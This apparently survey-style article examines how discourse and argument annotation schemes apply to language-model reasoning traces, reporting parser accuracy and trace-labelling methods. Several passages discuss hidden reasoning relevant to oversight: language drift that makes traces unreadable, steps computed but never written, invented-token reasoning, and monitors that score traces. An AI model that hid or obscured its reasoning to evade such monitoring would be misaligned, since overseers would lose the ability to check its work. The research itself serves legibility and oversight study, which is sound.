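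Suppose a parser builds the right tree but labels the last step as a sequence with two nuclei. Its span score is 2/2, and the other three scores are 1/2. A second parser joins (b) to (c) as a concession, then joins (a) to the result as another concession, with the later part as the nucleus both times. Only its span for the whole passage is right, so its span score is 1/2. The labels on that span match the reference, so the other scores are also 1/2. The two parsers have the same full score, but only the first has the right structure.

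Some researchers use an older scoring method that also counts single units. A parser that starts with the right boundaries always gets these units correct, so the older method gives higher scores. Scores from the two methods are not comparable.

### How accurate parsers are

The standard test for RST is a set of *Wall Street Journal* articles called RST-DT. Gessler and Zeldes measured how well parsers recovered its trees from raw text, with these results (in percent):

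| System | Unit boundaries | Span | Nuclearity | Relation | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, trained for the task | 98.2 | 76.7 | 66.4 | 56.4 | 55.1 |
| Ettin-400M, trained for the task | 96.7 | 75.2 | 64.6 | 54.3 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted with five examples | 66.3 | 46.3 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 28.2 |

The first row shows the best result so far on this test. For news articles, finding the units is nearly solved, but recovering the tree is not. People disagree about RST trees too, and Zeldes and colleagues describe parsers for English news as approaching human performance. Part of the gap between 55 and a perfect score of 100 therefore reflects uncertainty in the reference trees.

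Accuracy falls sharply as spans get longer. Given correct boundaries, every trained parser found 91–94% of two-unit spans. For spans of 9 to 16 units, the best one found 59%. For spans of 17 to 32 units in GUM, a corpus of texts from many genres, no parser got both the span and its labels right more than 19% of the time. These parsers are much more reliable at relating neighbouring clauses than at relating the larger parts of a document. Reasoning traces can run to hundreds of steps, so most of their larger structure would involve spans much longer than those parsers handle best.

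DeepSeek V4 Pro scored poorly partly because its output was malformed for 9 of the 38 test articles, which then scored zero. But malformed output does not explain everything. Gessler and Zeldes also tested a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model with software that prevented malformed output, and its full score was only 24.0. A trained parser with 150 million parameters scored 48.6.

Labelling relations is easier when the program already knows which spans to compare. The PDTB parser that Liu and Strube used was right on 89.6% of explicit relations and 67.8% of implicit ones. Explicit relations are easier because they contain a connective such as "but", which usually signals a contrast or concession in any text. For an implicit relation, the parser must infer the link from the content. People find this harder too. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which crowd workers agreed on 60% of labels, with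 a kappa of 0.45. Trained annotators on Liu and colleagues' own project agreed much more, with a kappa of 0.77 for the most detailed implicit labels.

*The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection* (Braud, Zeldes and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest recent comparison, a competition covering 16 languages. The organisers mapped the labels of six annotation frameworks onto a shared set of 17. Competitors had to label every pair of spans with a single model of at most 4 billion parameters. The winner averaged 71.2%, with 83.5% on the English PDTB and 73.1% on RST-DT.

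Li and Carenini (2025), in *BeDiscovER*, gave the same task to general-purpose models through prompts. The table compares the strongest model with the winner of the competition (accuracy in percent):

| Scheme | GPT-5-mini, prompted | Competition winner, trained |
|---|---|---|
| PDTB | 47.4 | 79.0 |
| RST | 46.6 | 64.9 |
| eRST | 36.0 | 71.8 |
| SDRT | 37.9 | 83.0 |

A newer model than GPT-5-mini would probably do better, but the gap may be due less to poor understanding of the text than to unfamiliar annotation conventions. For instance, the boundary between elaboration and background depends on rules that can't be guessed. Tomisaki and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On a Japanese translation of the Minecraft chats, GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 0.41 without examples, 0.60 with one annotated dialogue in its prompt and 0.72 with four. A much smaller model trained on the corpus reached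 0.79.

Sediqin and Argamon (2026) tested the same idea on RST in *RAG-RST*. They gave Llama-3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, pairs of units from news articles. Its F1 for relations was 0.738, which rose to 0.788 when a search program added the 50 most similar labelled pairs from GUM to the prompt. Sediqin and Argamon conclude that the examples supply the missing conventions.

There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. With 20 examples, the model's F1 was 0.728, slightly lower than with none. Sediqin and Argamon also chose the number of examples, 50, using the same data on which they reported the score. Even allowing for the tests' different labels and measures, 0.738 is surprisingly high for a small model with no training on the task, since it roughly matches the competition winner's accuracy on RST-DT.

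The paper also reports a full score of 0.674 for complete trees, well above Gessler and Zeldes's 55.1%, but it uses the older scoring method. Its comparison with earlier parsers lists a full score of 0.581 for one rival system, and Gessler and Zeldes quote the same figure for that system under the stricter method. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the difference in scoring.

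### What happens when the genre changes

Most of these results come from newspaper articles, and the English PDTB consists entirely of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989. Liu and colleagues built a corpus with the same kind of annotation for 16 genres, including conversations, fiction, textbooks, court transcripts and how-to guides. They then trained one classifier on each corpus and tested both on the new one (accuracy in percent):

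| Training text | Test text | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | News | 88.2 | 60.2 |
| News | 16 genres | 67.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 genres | 16 genres | 76.5 | 45.8 |

The classifier trained on news lost about 20 points on both explicit and implicit relations in the new corpus. Training on matching genres recovered only about 9 points for explicit relations and 5 for implicit ones. The rest of the loss probably has other causes. The new corpus has only about a quarter as many relations to learn from, and some of its genres may be harder. The news-trained classifier's accuracy also varied widely by genre. It was right on 72% of implicit relations in the new corpus's news articles, but on only 11% of those in conversations.

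Newer systems lose less accuracy on unfamiliar genres. In the 2025 competition, the winner scored 76.5% on GUM's eRST relations and 68.3% on GENTLE, a test set annotated the same way but covering eight genres that GUM lacks. One of these is mathematical proofs, which are probably the text most like a reasoning trace in any of the corpora. Braud and colleagues give only one score for all eight genres, which also include poetry, medical notes and threatening letters, so we can't tell how well the system handled proofs.

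Even dividing a text into units can be difficult. Fan, Banerjee and Strube (2025), in *HITS at DISRPT 2025*, describe a system whose F1 for finding units averaged 90.1 across 24 datasets but was 65.0 on transcripts of French meetings. They attribute the low score to missing full stops and capitals and to the hesitations and repetitions of speech. A competing system scored 88.7 on the same transcripts with sentence boundaries and 73.8 without them. Reasoning traces usually have punctuation, but they also contain hesitations, fragments and formulas.

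As in argument mining, high scores can come from patterns specific to one dataset. Tomisaki and colleagues altered the input to their trained parser to see what it relied on. Its predictions depended mainly on the relations already assigned to earlier units, and much less on what those units said. Most of the Japanese connectives and particles they examined made little difference, although the word for "but" mattered for recognising contrasts. In a building game, an instruction tends to lead to an action and then to an acknowledgement or a correction, so a parser could do well by learning that routine. It would then do worse on conversations that follow a different routine.

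### Whether discourse structure predicts argument structure

The discourse relations of evidence and cause resemble support in an argument, and concession resembles attack. If the resemblance is close enough, a good discourse parser could make argument mining unnecessary. Researchers can test this on the argumentative microtexts, 112 short texts in which people argue for or against a proposal, usually in about five segments. In *Parallel Discourse Annotations on a Corpus of Short Texts* (2016), Stede, Afantenos and colleagues added RST and SDRT analyses to the existing argument annotations and converted all three to a common format.

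Argument structure and RST structure overlap only partly. Support often appears in RST as reason or evidence, and attacks often appear as concession or antithesis, a relation in which the writer sets aside one idea in favour of another. The cloning paragraph from the previous section shows why the match is incomplete. In that paragraph, (a) armies could misuse cloning, for example to (b) produce obedient soldiers, but (c) shared moral values make this (d) very unlikely.

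An RST analysis would make (a–b) a concession and (d) the nucleus of the whole paragraph. Stab and Gurevych's scheme makes (a) the root claim and (d) a premise attacking it. Both analyses connect the same two halves of the paragraph but treat different halves as central.

The elaboration label also does not show whether a unit is a reason for a claim. Many RST annotators would label the example of the obedient soldiers in (b) an elaboration, and it supports the claim, but other elaborations only add background. Parsers also assign this label too often, according to Gessler and Zeldes. When a writer gives two separate reasons for one claim, RST may join the reasons to each other before joining the pair to the claim, whereas an argument graph would link each reason directly to the claim.

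Discourse relations can still help an argument parser. In *The Utility of Discourse Parsing Features for Predicting Argumentation Structure* (2019), Hewett, Rane and colleagues ran automatic discourse parsers on the microtexts. Adding the PDTB relations to the input of an existing argument parser improved its performance. The microtexts are a favourable case, however, because they are short, self-contained arguments in which nearly every sentence bears on the main claim.

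## What the schemes assume about writers, readers and finished text

Most annotation schemes are based on essays, news articles and other texts that a person wrote for other people and could revise before they read them. The schemes therefore assume that the writer wants to inform or persuade a reader, that the writer stands by the whole text, that a reader can supply whatever the writer left out, and that the words have their ordinary meanings. All four assumptions are doubtful for reasoning traces, though some schemes depend on them more than others.

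### A text without a reader

RST depends more than the other schemes on the text having a reader. Step (6) of the pens trace checks that £8 for 12 pens matches £2 for 3, and an annotator would probably label it as evidence for the £8 in step (5). But in RST that label implies that the writer wants to remove a reader's doubts about the £8, and nothing in the model's training required its trace to do that.

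Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, propose a different account of what a trace is for. They compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while they solve a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write whatever they needed for the next interval, perhaps in private shorthand, and might do several sums mentally before writing only the result. Likewise, the model needs only the text to carry information from one token to the next. In practice, models also store intermediate results to save time, but they could recompute these from the text. Levy and colleagues therefore call the trace an externalised computational state. Unlike a log of what has already happened, a state only has to contain what the next step needs. On this view, step (6) matters for its effect on what the model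 writes next, and it isn't addressed to a reader, even one who finds it convincing.

RST's definitions could still apply if we treated the model as its own reader. Step (6) would then count as evidence if it made the model more likely to keep the £8. This definition is coherent, and Du and colleagues measured something close to it by running a model many times from each point in a trace. But annotators can't apply it by reading, because they can only judge how the sentence would affect an ordinary reader if a person had written it.

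The assumption is partly true. Models learn to write from human text, most of which has readers, and developers sometimes reward readability, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. So a trace can be useful to a reader without being written for one. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured this usefulness by giving two small models the opening part of a larger model's trace and recording how often they finished the problem correctly as that part grew longer. They compared 12 open-weight reasoning models, using only problems that all the larger models had solved.

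The more accurate models tended to write slightly less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-oss-120B was the most accurate but came eleventh for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, ranking third for accuracy and first for usefulness. These results fit the idea that training for correct answers doesn't teach a model to explain itself. The evidence is indirect because the readers were small language models, and a mathematician might still understand a trace they couldn't follow.

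Other schemes depend less on the text having an intended reader. In argument mining, a premise can support a claim whether or not anyone needs persuading, and PDTB annotators can choose a connective for any text that makes sense to them.

### A text that nobody has revised

An essay writer usually knows the conclusion before finishing the final draft, so many paragraphs in the persuasive essays begin with a claim and then give the reasons. Writers usually mark a statement that counts against their position with a word such as "admittedly". In the cloning paragraph, the author concedes that armies could misuse cloning, but a reader can still tell where the author stands.

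In the pens trace, step (2) asserts without qualification that 12 divided by 3 is 3, and step (4) contradicts it. An argument graph could label this an attack, the same label it would use for the objection to cloning. But the essay writer considered the objection and the reply together and arranged them for effect, whereas the model wrote (2) as a step towards its answer and later dropped it. A scheme that treats the whole text as one settled position cannot show this difference. A later section covers the separate task of deciding which statements a trace still relies on at the end.

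RST has a related problem, because its tree has to cover the whole text. If a model spends most of a trace on an approach it abandons, the tree still has to include that approach. An annotator could make it a satellite of the successful solution, but few of the standard relations describe a failed attempt.

The order of statements also means something different in a trace. Lee and colleagues observe that a statement in well-organised writing often depends on something that comes later, whereas a statement in a trace can depend only on what came before, as in improvised speech. If a model states an answer and then justifies it, the justification can't have helped to produce the answer because the model hadn't written it yet. In an essay, a reason given after a claim may well be what led the author to make it.

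### Unstated premises and unwritten steps

Both people and models leave things out. The cloning paragraph omits the premise that people act on their moral values. This is common knowledge, so the author could reasonably expect readers to supply it. A proposed premise is acceptable if it completes the argument and the author would accept it. PDTB's implicit relations use a similar idea, since an annotator who inserts "because" is judging what a reader would understand.

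A step that a model computed without writing down is another matter. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Suppose that a program writes one number at a time and uses the earlier ones to compute the next. It might reach 42 by multiplying pairs of earlier numbers and adding the results:

1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42

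The program could also get 42 by multiplying the latest number, 14, by 18/6, following a different formula for the same sequence. It would write exactly the same text either way. A reader who knows one of the formulas can give a valid justification for 42, but can't tell from the numbers whether the program used that formula.

The test for unstated premises finds a premise that would make the argument a good one, but the analyst of a trace may want to know what the program actually did. The number of missing steps is also uncertain. Levy and colleagues describe a program that computes two Catalan numbers at a time and writes only the second, so its output has gaps that nothing in the text marks.

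The pens trace has a gap of this kind between (3) and (4). The model writes that the price is £6, then "Wait", then the correct division. It may have noticed that 3 × 3 is 9, not 12, compared £6 with some rough estimate, or written "Wait" before arriving at the correction. A reader might assume the first explanation, and its arithmetic is correct, but the text gives no reason to prefer it.

Language models seem able to use steps they don't write. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that many leading models solved some simple problems more accurately when irrelevant filler text came before the answer. A later section covers experiments on how well traces match the underlying computation. Annotators can add a premise that makes a step valid to help check the mathematics, but they should not put it in the graph as something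 the model thought.

### Words that drift from their ordinary meanings

The final assumption is that the text is in ordinary language, which is true of most published traces but not all. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a passage from GPT-5's internal reasoning that includes the fragment "Ear illusions" between pieces of broken punctuation. It also cites Jose (2025), who found that reasoning models sometimes write unintelligible passages and that removing them made the models considerably less accurate. If so, the passages are not just noise, even though people can't read them.

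Sullivan and Koller set out to explain how such language arises. They define a model's language drift as the distance between what people would write in response to a prompt x and what the model π writes, averaged over prompts:

drift(π) = average over x of KL( human text given x ‖ π's text given x )

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when two probability distributions are identical, and it becomes very large when the model almost never writes things that people often write. Sullivan and Koller prove that reinforcement learning on final answers alone sets no upper limit on drift. The reward depends only on how often the model reaches the right answer, so any kind of trace that leads there can earn it. Supervised training on written solutions does set a limit, because the model also has to reproduce the solutions.

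Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can achieve. They conclude that developers may not be able to keep traces readable without sacrificing performance, but this goes further than the proof supports. Their measure covers the final answer as well as the trace, and it assumes that people have some chance of giving any wrong answer. By this measure, a model drifts without limit as it grows more certain of the right answer, even if it writes every trace in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that changes in the answers alone can produce the result, but reply that when people tend to get a problem wrong, a human-like trace that leads to the right answer must have changed its meaning. That may be true of some hard problems, but it doesn't follow that the vocabulary has to change.

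Sullivan and Koller proved that drift can happen, then ran experiments to test whether it does. They trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on school mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning for some runs and supervised training for others. Three other small models read part of each trace, without the question, and guessed the answer it would reach. For Llama and Gemma, the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow, even among models of similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

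Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems before training, compared with 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift occurs when a model has to learn something new rather than just use an existing ability more reliably. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from three small models and one dataset, and none of the traces became as strange as the GPT-5 passage.

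In their example of a drifted trace, a Llama model had to work out the cost of grooming a dog, but its trace referred to the cost of the dog. Because the words and grammar were ordinary, a parser would process the sentence as usual and give no warning that a phrase had changed its meaning, which makes this drift more worrying than gibberish. Researchers could not solve the problem by learning one model's usage. Llama and Gemma runs that began from the same model and used the same data had more trouble following each other's traces after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction.

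Developers can also deliberately abandon ordinary language. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a way to train models to reason in short sequences of invented tokens. These sequences are up to 12 times shorter than a verbal trace, and performance is similar. Schemes based on connectives or clauses would not apply to them.

### Thinking aloud

Reasoning traces may be closer to the transcripts of think-aloud studies, in which people say whatever comes to mind while solving a problem, than to essays. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who did much to establish the method in the 1980s, advised researchers not to ask participants for explanations, because explaining can change how people think. The transcripts therefore contain false starts and gaps, and the speakers aren't trying to persuade anyone.

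This resembles a trace much more than an essay does, but a person who stops talking can go on thinking, while a model has to continue from the text. The text is therefore part of the model's process as well as a possible record of it. Training also acts on the whole trace by rewarding the final answer, and no one trains a student's muttering in this way.

Think-aloud studies also have their own annotation schemes. The education researcher Alan Schoenfeld developed one from hundreds of hours of recordings in which people worked on unfamiliar mathematics problems. He divided their work into episodes of reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying, and later added monitoring, for remarks about how the work is going. In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied these seven labels to sentences from DeepSeek-R1's traces.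 In the pens trace, (1) would be reading, (2), (3) and (5) implementing, and (6) verifying. Step (4) is harder to label because "wait" is monitoring and the rest of the sentence is a calculation.

Li, Zhang and colleagues found that models write out smaller steps in their traces than people do when thinking aloud, such as planning how to verify something, so they also gave each paragraph a broader label. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) dropped the paragraph labels but added an eighth label for giving the answer, because models are trained to present a final answer in a set format. GPT-5 then labelled about 411,000 sentences from 15 models. On a sample that people had also labelled, its labels matched theirs 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83.

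Under these labels, 14.0% of QwQ-32B's tokens went to exploring and 11.1% to verifying, compared with 0.9% and 3.4% for its ordinary counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B. Other researchers have used the labels to check whether shortened traces lose any particular kind of step. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026), which presents a method for shortening traces, found that the proportions barely changed.

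Schoenfeld's episodes avoid most of the difficulties with readers and finished texts, because he designed them for work in progress. However, they label sentences without linking them, so they can show that a model verified something but not which step it verified.

### Unplanned speech and conversation

Like a model writing a reasoning trace, a person speaking without preparation can't delete earlier words. If a speaker says "turn left, no, right at the bank", listeners understand that "right" replaces "left". A scheme for speech therefore needs a way to mark one stretch of words as a replacement for another, which essay schemes lack. Speakers usually correct themselves within a few words, but a model may complete a whole solution before checking an early step, so the correction can be far from the mistake.

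A trace could also be read as a conversation, which would suit SDRT. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models simulate discussions between different points of view. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for four features of conversation in traces from 8,262 problems: questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliation. After allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1's traces were about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective.

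These features can develop without any direct reward. When Kim and colleagues rewarded small models only for accuracy and format during training, conversational behaviour still increased. In another experiment, they took a small reasoning model and strengthened an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". The model's accuracy on arithmetic puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Conversation in general seems to explain little of this gain, since strengthening randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening unrelated ones.

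It is less clear that the traces contain separate voices. Gemini could usually identify who was speaking in transcripts of public debates with the names removed, with about 82% accuracy when there were two speakers. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how often Gemini would find several voices in the notes of one person weighing up options.

People in a conversation also know different things, and they ask questions largely because someone else may know the answer. In a trace, every "participant" is the same model with access to the same text, so a question can't be a request for information that another speaker has. Labels such as question, answer and correction can still describe how the sentences fit together, but labels that depend on what each speaker believes or has agreed to are much harder to justify, because a trace may have no stable speakers.

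### Describing a text without a theory of its author

Much of this may not matter if the aim is only to describe the text. A linguist can label a clause that begins with "because" in an anonymous document without knowing who wrote it or why. Lee and colleagues' annotators agreed closely about traces without settling whether a model has intentions. When a model commented on one of its own earlier steps in mathematics and science problems, Lee and colleagues recorded whether the comment was approving, uncertain or negative. Another model judged 78.1% of the steps with approving comments to be correct, compared with 66.2% for uncertain comments and 45.6% for negative ones. A monitoring program could use this pattern without anyone deciding whether the model felt doubt.

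This defence works well for labels that depend on what the text contains, such as restating an earlier step, contradicting it or calculating from it, but less well for RST's evidence relation, whose definition mentions the writer's purpose. Annotators might agree perfectly about which sentences look like attempts to convince someone, but this would only show that the sentences give people the same impression.

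The defence also does not explain the model's answer. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the steps that had substantially changed a model's chance of reaching its final answer. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum the data allowed. Training a model for the task helped considerably when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right.

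## Dividing a trace into units and naming what each does

Before labelling a trace, an analyst has to decide where one unit ends and the next begins. Analysts usually cut at blank lines, at the ends of sentences, or between clauses with different functions, and the choice affects what the labels can record.

### Where to cut

Du and colleagues split traces at blank lines, which are the easiest boundary for a program to find. But *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1's line breaks do not consistently match its units of thought. If the model had written steps (2) to (5) of the pens trace as one paragraph, that paragraph would contain the wrong division, the £6, the correction and the £8, so an analyst could not sensibly mark it as right or wrong.

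Cutting at sentences avoids this. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, argue that sentences are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to run several reasoning steps together. A sentence can still do two jobs, though. The model might have merged (5) with the start of (6):

> So 4 × 2 = £8, but I should check that against the price of 3.

The first half is a calculation, which is right or wrong. The second half states the next step. If the analyst labels the whole sentence as a calculation, the label omits the decision to check, and if the analyst labels it as a plan, the label omits the £8 that the final answer in (7) depends on. Lee and colleagues therefore split a sentence when its halves have different functions.

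Under their guidelines, annotators keep an opening like "Wait" or "I think that" attached to a statement that belongs to the solution, so step (4), "Wait, 12 divided by 3 is 4", stays whole. But a fragment as short as "Numerator:" can be a unit if it introduces the next step.

Formulas make these boundaries hard to find automatically because they contain line breaks and full stops that don't mark a boundary. Lee and colleagues first split a trace at paragraph breaks, but only where the text before the break ends with a full stop and the text after it begins with a capital letter. This keeps a series of equations together. A language model then divides each paragraph further. In 95.6% of the mismatches between the model's divisions and a person's, one had divided a sentence that the other had left whole. The model had made the extra division in about two-thirds of those cases. Based on examples,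 the researchers judge that this rarely changes the overall shape of the graph.

A general-purpose sentence splitter may do much worse. Kim and Yang (2026) used spaCy, a standard software library, in *TRACE*, a method for scoring the structure of traces. On one set of prompts, spaCy found an average of 197 sentences per trace for DeepSeek-R1 and 40 for QwQ-32B, although QwQ-32B's traces were a third longer. That is about 20 tokens per sentence for DeepSeek-R1 and 130 for QwQ-32B. Unless the figure is a misprint, the splitter probably missed most of QwQ-32B's sentence boundaries, in which case any score averaged over sentences would mean different things for the two models.

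### Eight labels for what a unit does

Lee and colleagues annotated 31 traces by hand, about 2,100 units in all. Language models then applied the same scheme to 1,260 traces, or about 248,000 units. These came from the three reasoning models and two ordinary models introduced earlier, each of which answered 30 AIME problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 24 debating questions, such as whether to prohibit flag burning. The scheme has eight labels, shown here with invented examples about the pens:

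| Label | What the unit does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Announces what comes next | "Let me count the groups of 3." |
| Fact | Adds outside knowledge | "A pound is 100 pence." |
| Reasoning | Derives something from earlier units | "12 divided by 3 is 4." |
| Restatement | Repeats the question or an earlier unit | "The pens cost £2 for 3." |
| Assumption | Adopts a premise that may be false | "Suppose single pens cost 70p." |
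| Example | Illustrates a general idea | "Take 6 pens, which cost £4." |
| Reflection | Comments on an earlier unit | "That looks too low." |
| Conclusion | Asserts an answer to the question | "The answer is £8." |

Only some of these categories resemble the claims and premises of argument mining. Facts and reasoning could serve as premises, and a conclusion is a claim. Planning and reflection have no real equivalent in Stab and Gurevych's essay scheme, which would leave such sentences outside the argument.

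Several boundaries between labels depend on conventions that annotators have to learn. Under the guidelines, "2^10 is 1024" is a fact because anyone could know it without seeing the problem. "12 divided by 3 is 4" looks much the same, but it counts as reasoning because its numbers come from the question. Annotators disagreed most often about whether a unit was reasoning or something else. In one case, the model wrote that it could find a point's coordinates with the midpoint formula, since another point was a midpoint. One annotator labelled this reasoning and the other planning. Both labels are defensible because the sentence draws an inference about what to do.

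The annotators' alpha of 0.885 shows that such disputes were uncommon, at least among co-authors who worked from the same unit boundaries. The hand-annotated sample is also narrow, since all 31 traces came from a preview version of QwQ-32B and were about mathematics, physics or chemistry. The scheme may suit debating traces equally well, but nobody has measured how well independent annotators agree on them. The only human check of those labels was by one person, who corrected ten automatic annotations.

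Gemini 3 Flash was the best automatic labeller of the five models tested, with an F1 of 0.865, and GPT-5-mini was the weakest, with 0.792. Both labelled units that humans had already marked out, so they would probably score lower on raw text, where they would also have to find the boundaries. The typical mistake, at least for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored close to Gemini 3 Flash, was to label facts, reflections and conclusions as reasoning, the most common category. The labellers also sometimes found no conclusion in a trace, so Lee and colleagues added a separate step that always selects at least one. This is sensible for traces that answer the question, but it would also assign a conclusion to a trace that breaks off or gives up.

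Annotating all 1,260 traces, including the links between units, cost about $2,600, or roughly $2 each. That is affordable for research but expensive for a company that wants to monitor millions of traces a day.

### Sentence roles and stages

Bogdan and colleagues also use eight labels, but theirs describe a sentence's role in solving the problem. They had GPT-4o label 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. About a third of the sentences were active computation and a fifth were fact retrieval. Plan generation and uncertainty management, which includes backtracking, each made up about 15%. The other labels are problem setup, result consolidation, self-checking and final answer emission. They wanted to find out which kinds of sentence influence the answer, a question discussed in a later section.

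*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* gives a coarser description, dividing the whole trace into stages. R1 first defines the problem in its own words. In the next stage, the "bloom cycle", it breaks the problem down and reaches a first answer. One or more "reconstruction cycles" follow, in which R1 rechecks the answer or tries another approach, and the trace ends with a final decision. The bloom cycle is typically the longest. In the last stage, R1 often does little more than express confidence, because it has already done the checking.

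The three schemes would probably label the pens trace as follows:

| Step | Unit label | Sentence role | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) I need the price of 12 pens | Restatement | Problem setup | Problem definition |
| (2) 12 divided by 3 is 3 | Reasoning | Active computation | Bloom |
| (3) So 3 × 2 = £6 | Conclusion | Active computation | Bloom |
| (4) Wait, 12 divided by 3 is 4 | Reasoning | Uncertainty management | Bloom |
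| (5) So 4 × 2 = £8 | Conclusion | Active computation | Bloom |
| (6) Check: 8/12 is about 0.67, and so is 2/3 | Reasoning | Self-checking | Reconstruction |
| (7) The answer is £8 | Conclusion | Final answer emission | Final decision |

Step (4) is the most important one for understanding this trace, but the stages don't distinguish it, because a correction in the middle of a first attempt belongs to the bloom cycle along with everything around it. The sentence roles do mark (4) as unusual, but the label doesn't show that it contains a calculation someone could verify. Lee and colleagues make the same complaint about self-checking, which covers both the announcement of a check and the arithmetic that performs it. In their scheme, (2) and (4) have the same label even though (4) corrects (2). The scheme records the correction as a link between them, so its unit labels are least informative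 on their own.

These schemes suit different purposes, and none is simply more accurate than the others. Stages are enough to estimate how much of a trace comes after the first answer, and sentence roles work for counting how often a model expresses doubt. Grading individual steps requires labels that separate statements about the problem from statements about the work.

### Finding labels without choosing them in advance

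All these categories came from researchers' ideas about reasoning. In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) tried to derive labels from the traces themselves. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 models on eight benchmarks and looked at the first three words of each sentence. They kept an opening if it appeared in at least 100 traces and three benchmarks and its words were all among the 2,000 most common. This left 5,464 openings, such as "let me check" and "so the answer".

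A small language model converted each opening into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard clustering method sorted the openings into groups. A stretch of text starts at one of these openings and runs until the next, so it can include several sentences. The researchers tried between six and eleven groups and chose seven, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the grouping best at that number, with a kappa of 0.69. A language model then named the groups:

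| Operator | Typical openings |
|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think", "let me verify" |
| Grounding | "I need to", "the question is" |
| Constraining | "we need to", "so we need" |
| Inferring | "so the answer", "yes" |
| Qualifying | "hmm", "but the problem" |
| Hypothesizing | "alternatively perhaps", "so perhaps" |
| Backtracking | "wait", "wait no" |

Once the groups exist, labelling a trace takes less than a millisecond, because the program only looks up each opening in a list. The method also covers more models than any of the hand-made schemes, and all seven operators appeared in every model's traces.

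It is less clear that the operators describe what the text does. Three language models assigned passages to the seven groups with 70–76% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. But their instructions listed the 12 most typical openings of each group, so they could have done well by matching phrases. The published example suggests that the labels often miss a passage's function. It gives the label "inferring" to a sentence that restates the task, and "hypothesizing" to "Therefore, the possible integer roots are the factors of −14", which states a firm consequence of a theorem. The trace's final answer, which also begins with "Therefore", is labelled "qualifying". "I need to" and "we need to" fall into different groups, grounding and constraining, although the choice of pronoun may only reflect a model's style.

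The operators partly capture style. A classifier that used the operators and the wording of the openings identified which of the 12 models had written a trace 80% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. This complicates the paper's other main result, that the sequence of operators helps predict whether an answer is correct. The researchers measured this with AUC, the probability that a program ranks a random correct trace above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. They reached 0.70 when comparing only traces that answered the same problem, which removes the effect of the problem's difficulty. But those traces came from 12 models of different ability, so some of that 0.70 could come from recognising the style of a stronger model.

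The predictive value also depended on problem difficulty. Lee, Queen and Zou grouped the first four operators in the table as committal and the other three as reflective. On easy problems, which more than two-thirds of the models solved, correct traces favoured committal operators much more than incorrect traces did, and this difference alone gave an AUC of 0.76. On hard problems, which fewer than a third solved, the AUC was 0.48, no better than chance. A monitor that treated reflective language as a warning sign would therefore be least useful on hard problems, where models fail most often.

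### Toulmin's elements as a score

Kim and Yang take six of their labels from Toulmin's theory of argument: claim, data (or evidence), warrant, backing, qualifier and rebuttal. They add two more, monitoring and evaluation, based on the psychologist John Flavell's work on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Monitoring covers tracking progress and noticing errors, and evaluation covers judging whether the reasoning is right. A sentence can have several labels or none.

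The researchers trained a small classifier on about 100,000 sentences labelled by GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three researchers then labelled 400 sentences as a test. Their kappa was 0.672, well below the agreement among Lee and colleagues' annotators, and the classifier's average F1 against their labels was 0.666. It scored highest on qualifiers, at 0.821, because words such as "probably" make them easy to identify. It scored lowest on warrants, at 0.547, because they are hard to distinguish from backing or evidence even when a model writes them down.

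Because 0.666 and 0.672 are similar, Kim and Yang conclude that the classifier is close to the limit set by human disagreement. But the two numbers are not comparable, because kappa corrects for chance and F1 does not. To find that limit, they would need to calculate the F1 of one annotator's labels against another's.

The labels feed into a score, also called TRACE:

TRACE = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence

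State validity measures how well each sentence's labels match a list of approved combinations, averaged over all sentences. The list contains claim, evidence, warrant, backing and evaluation individually, along with five pairs of these, such as claim with evidence. The match is the number of labels that the sentence and the closest approved combination share, divided by the number that appear in either. A plain claim scores 1. A claim with a qualifier scores 1/2, because it shares one of its two labels with the closest approved combination, claim alone. Monitoring, a qualifier or a rebuttal on its own scores 0, and so does a sentence with no label.

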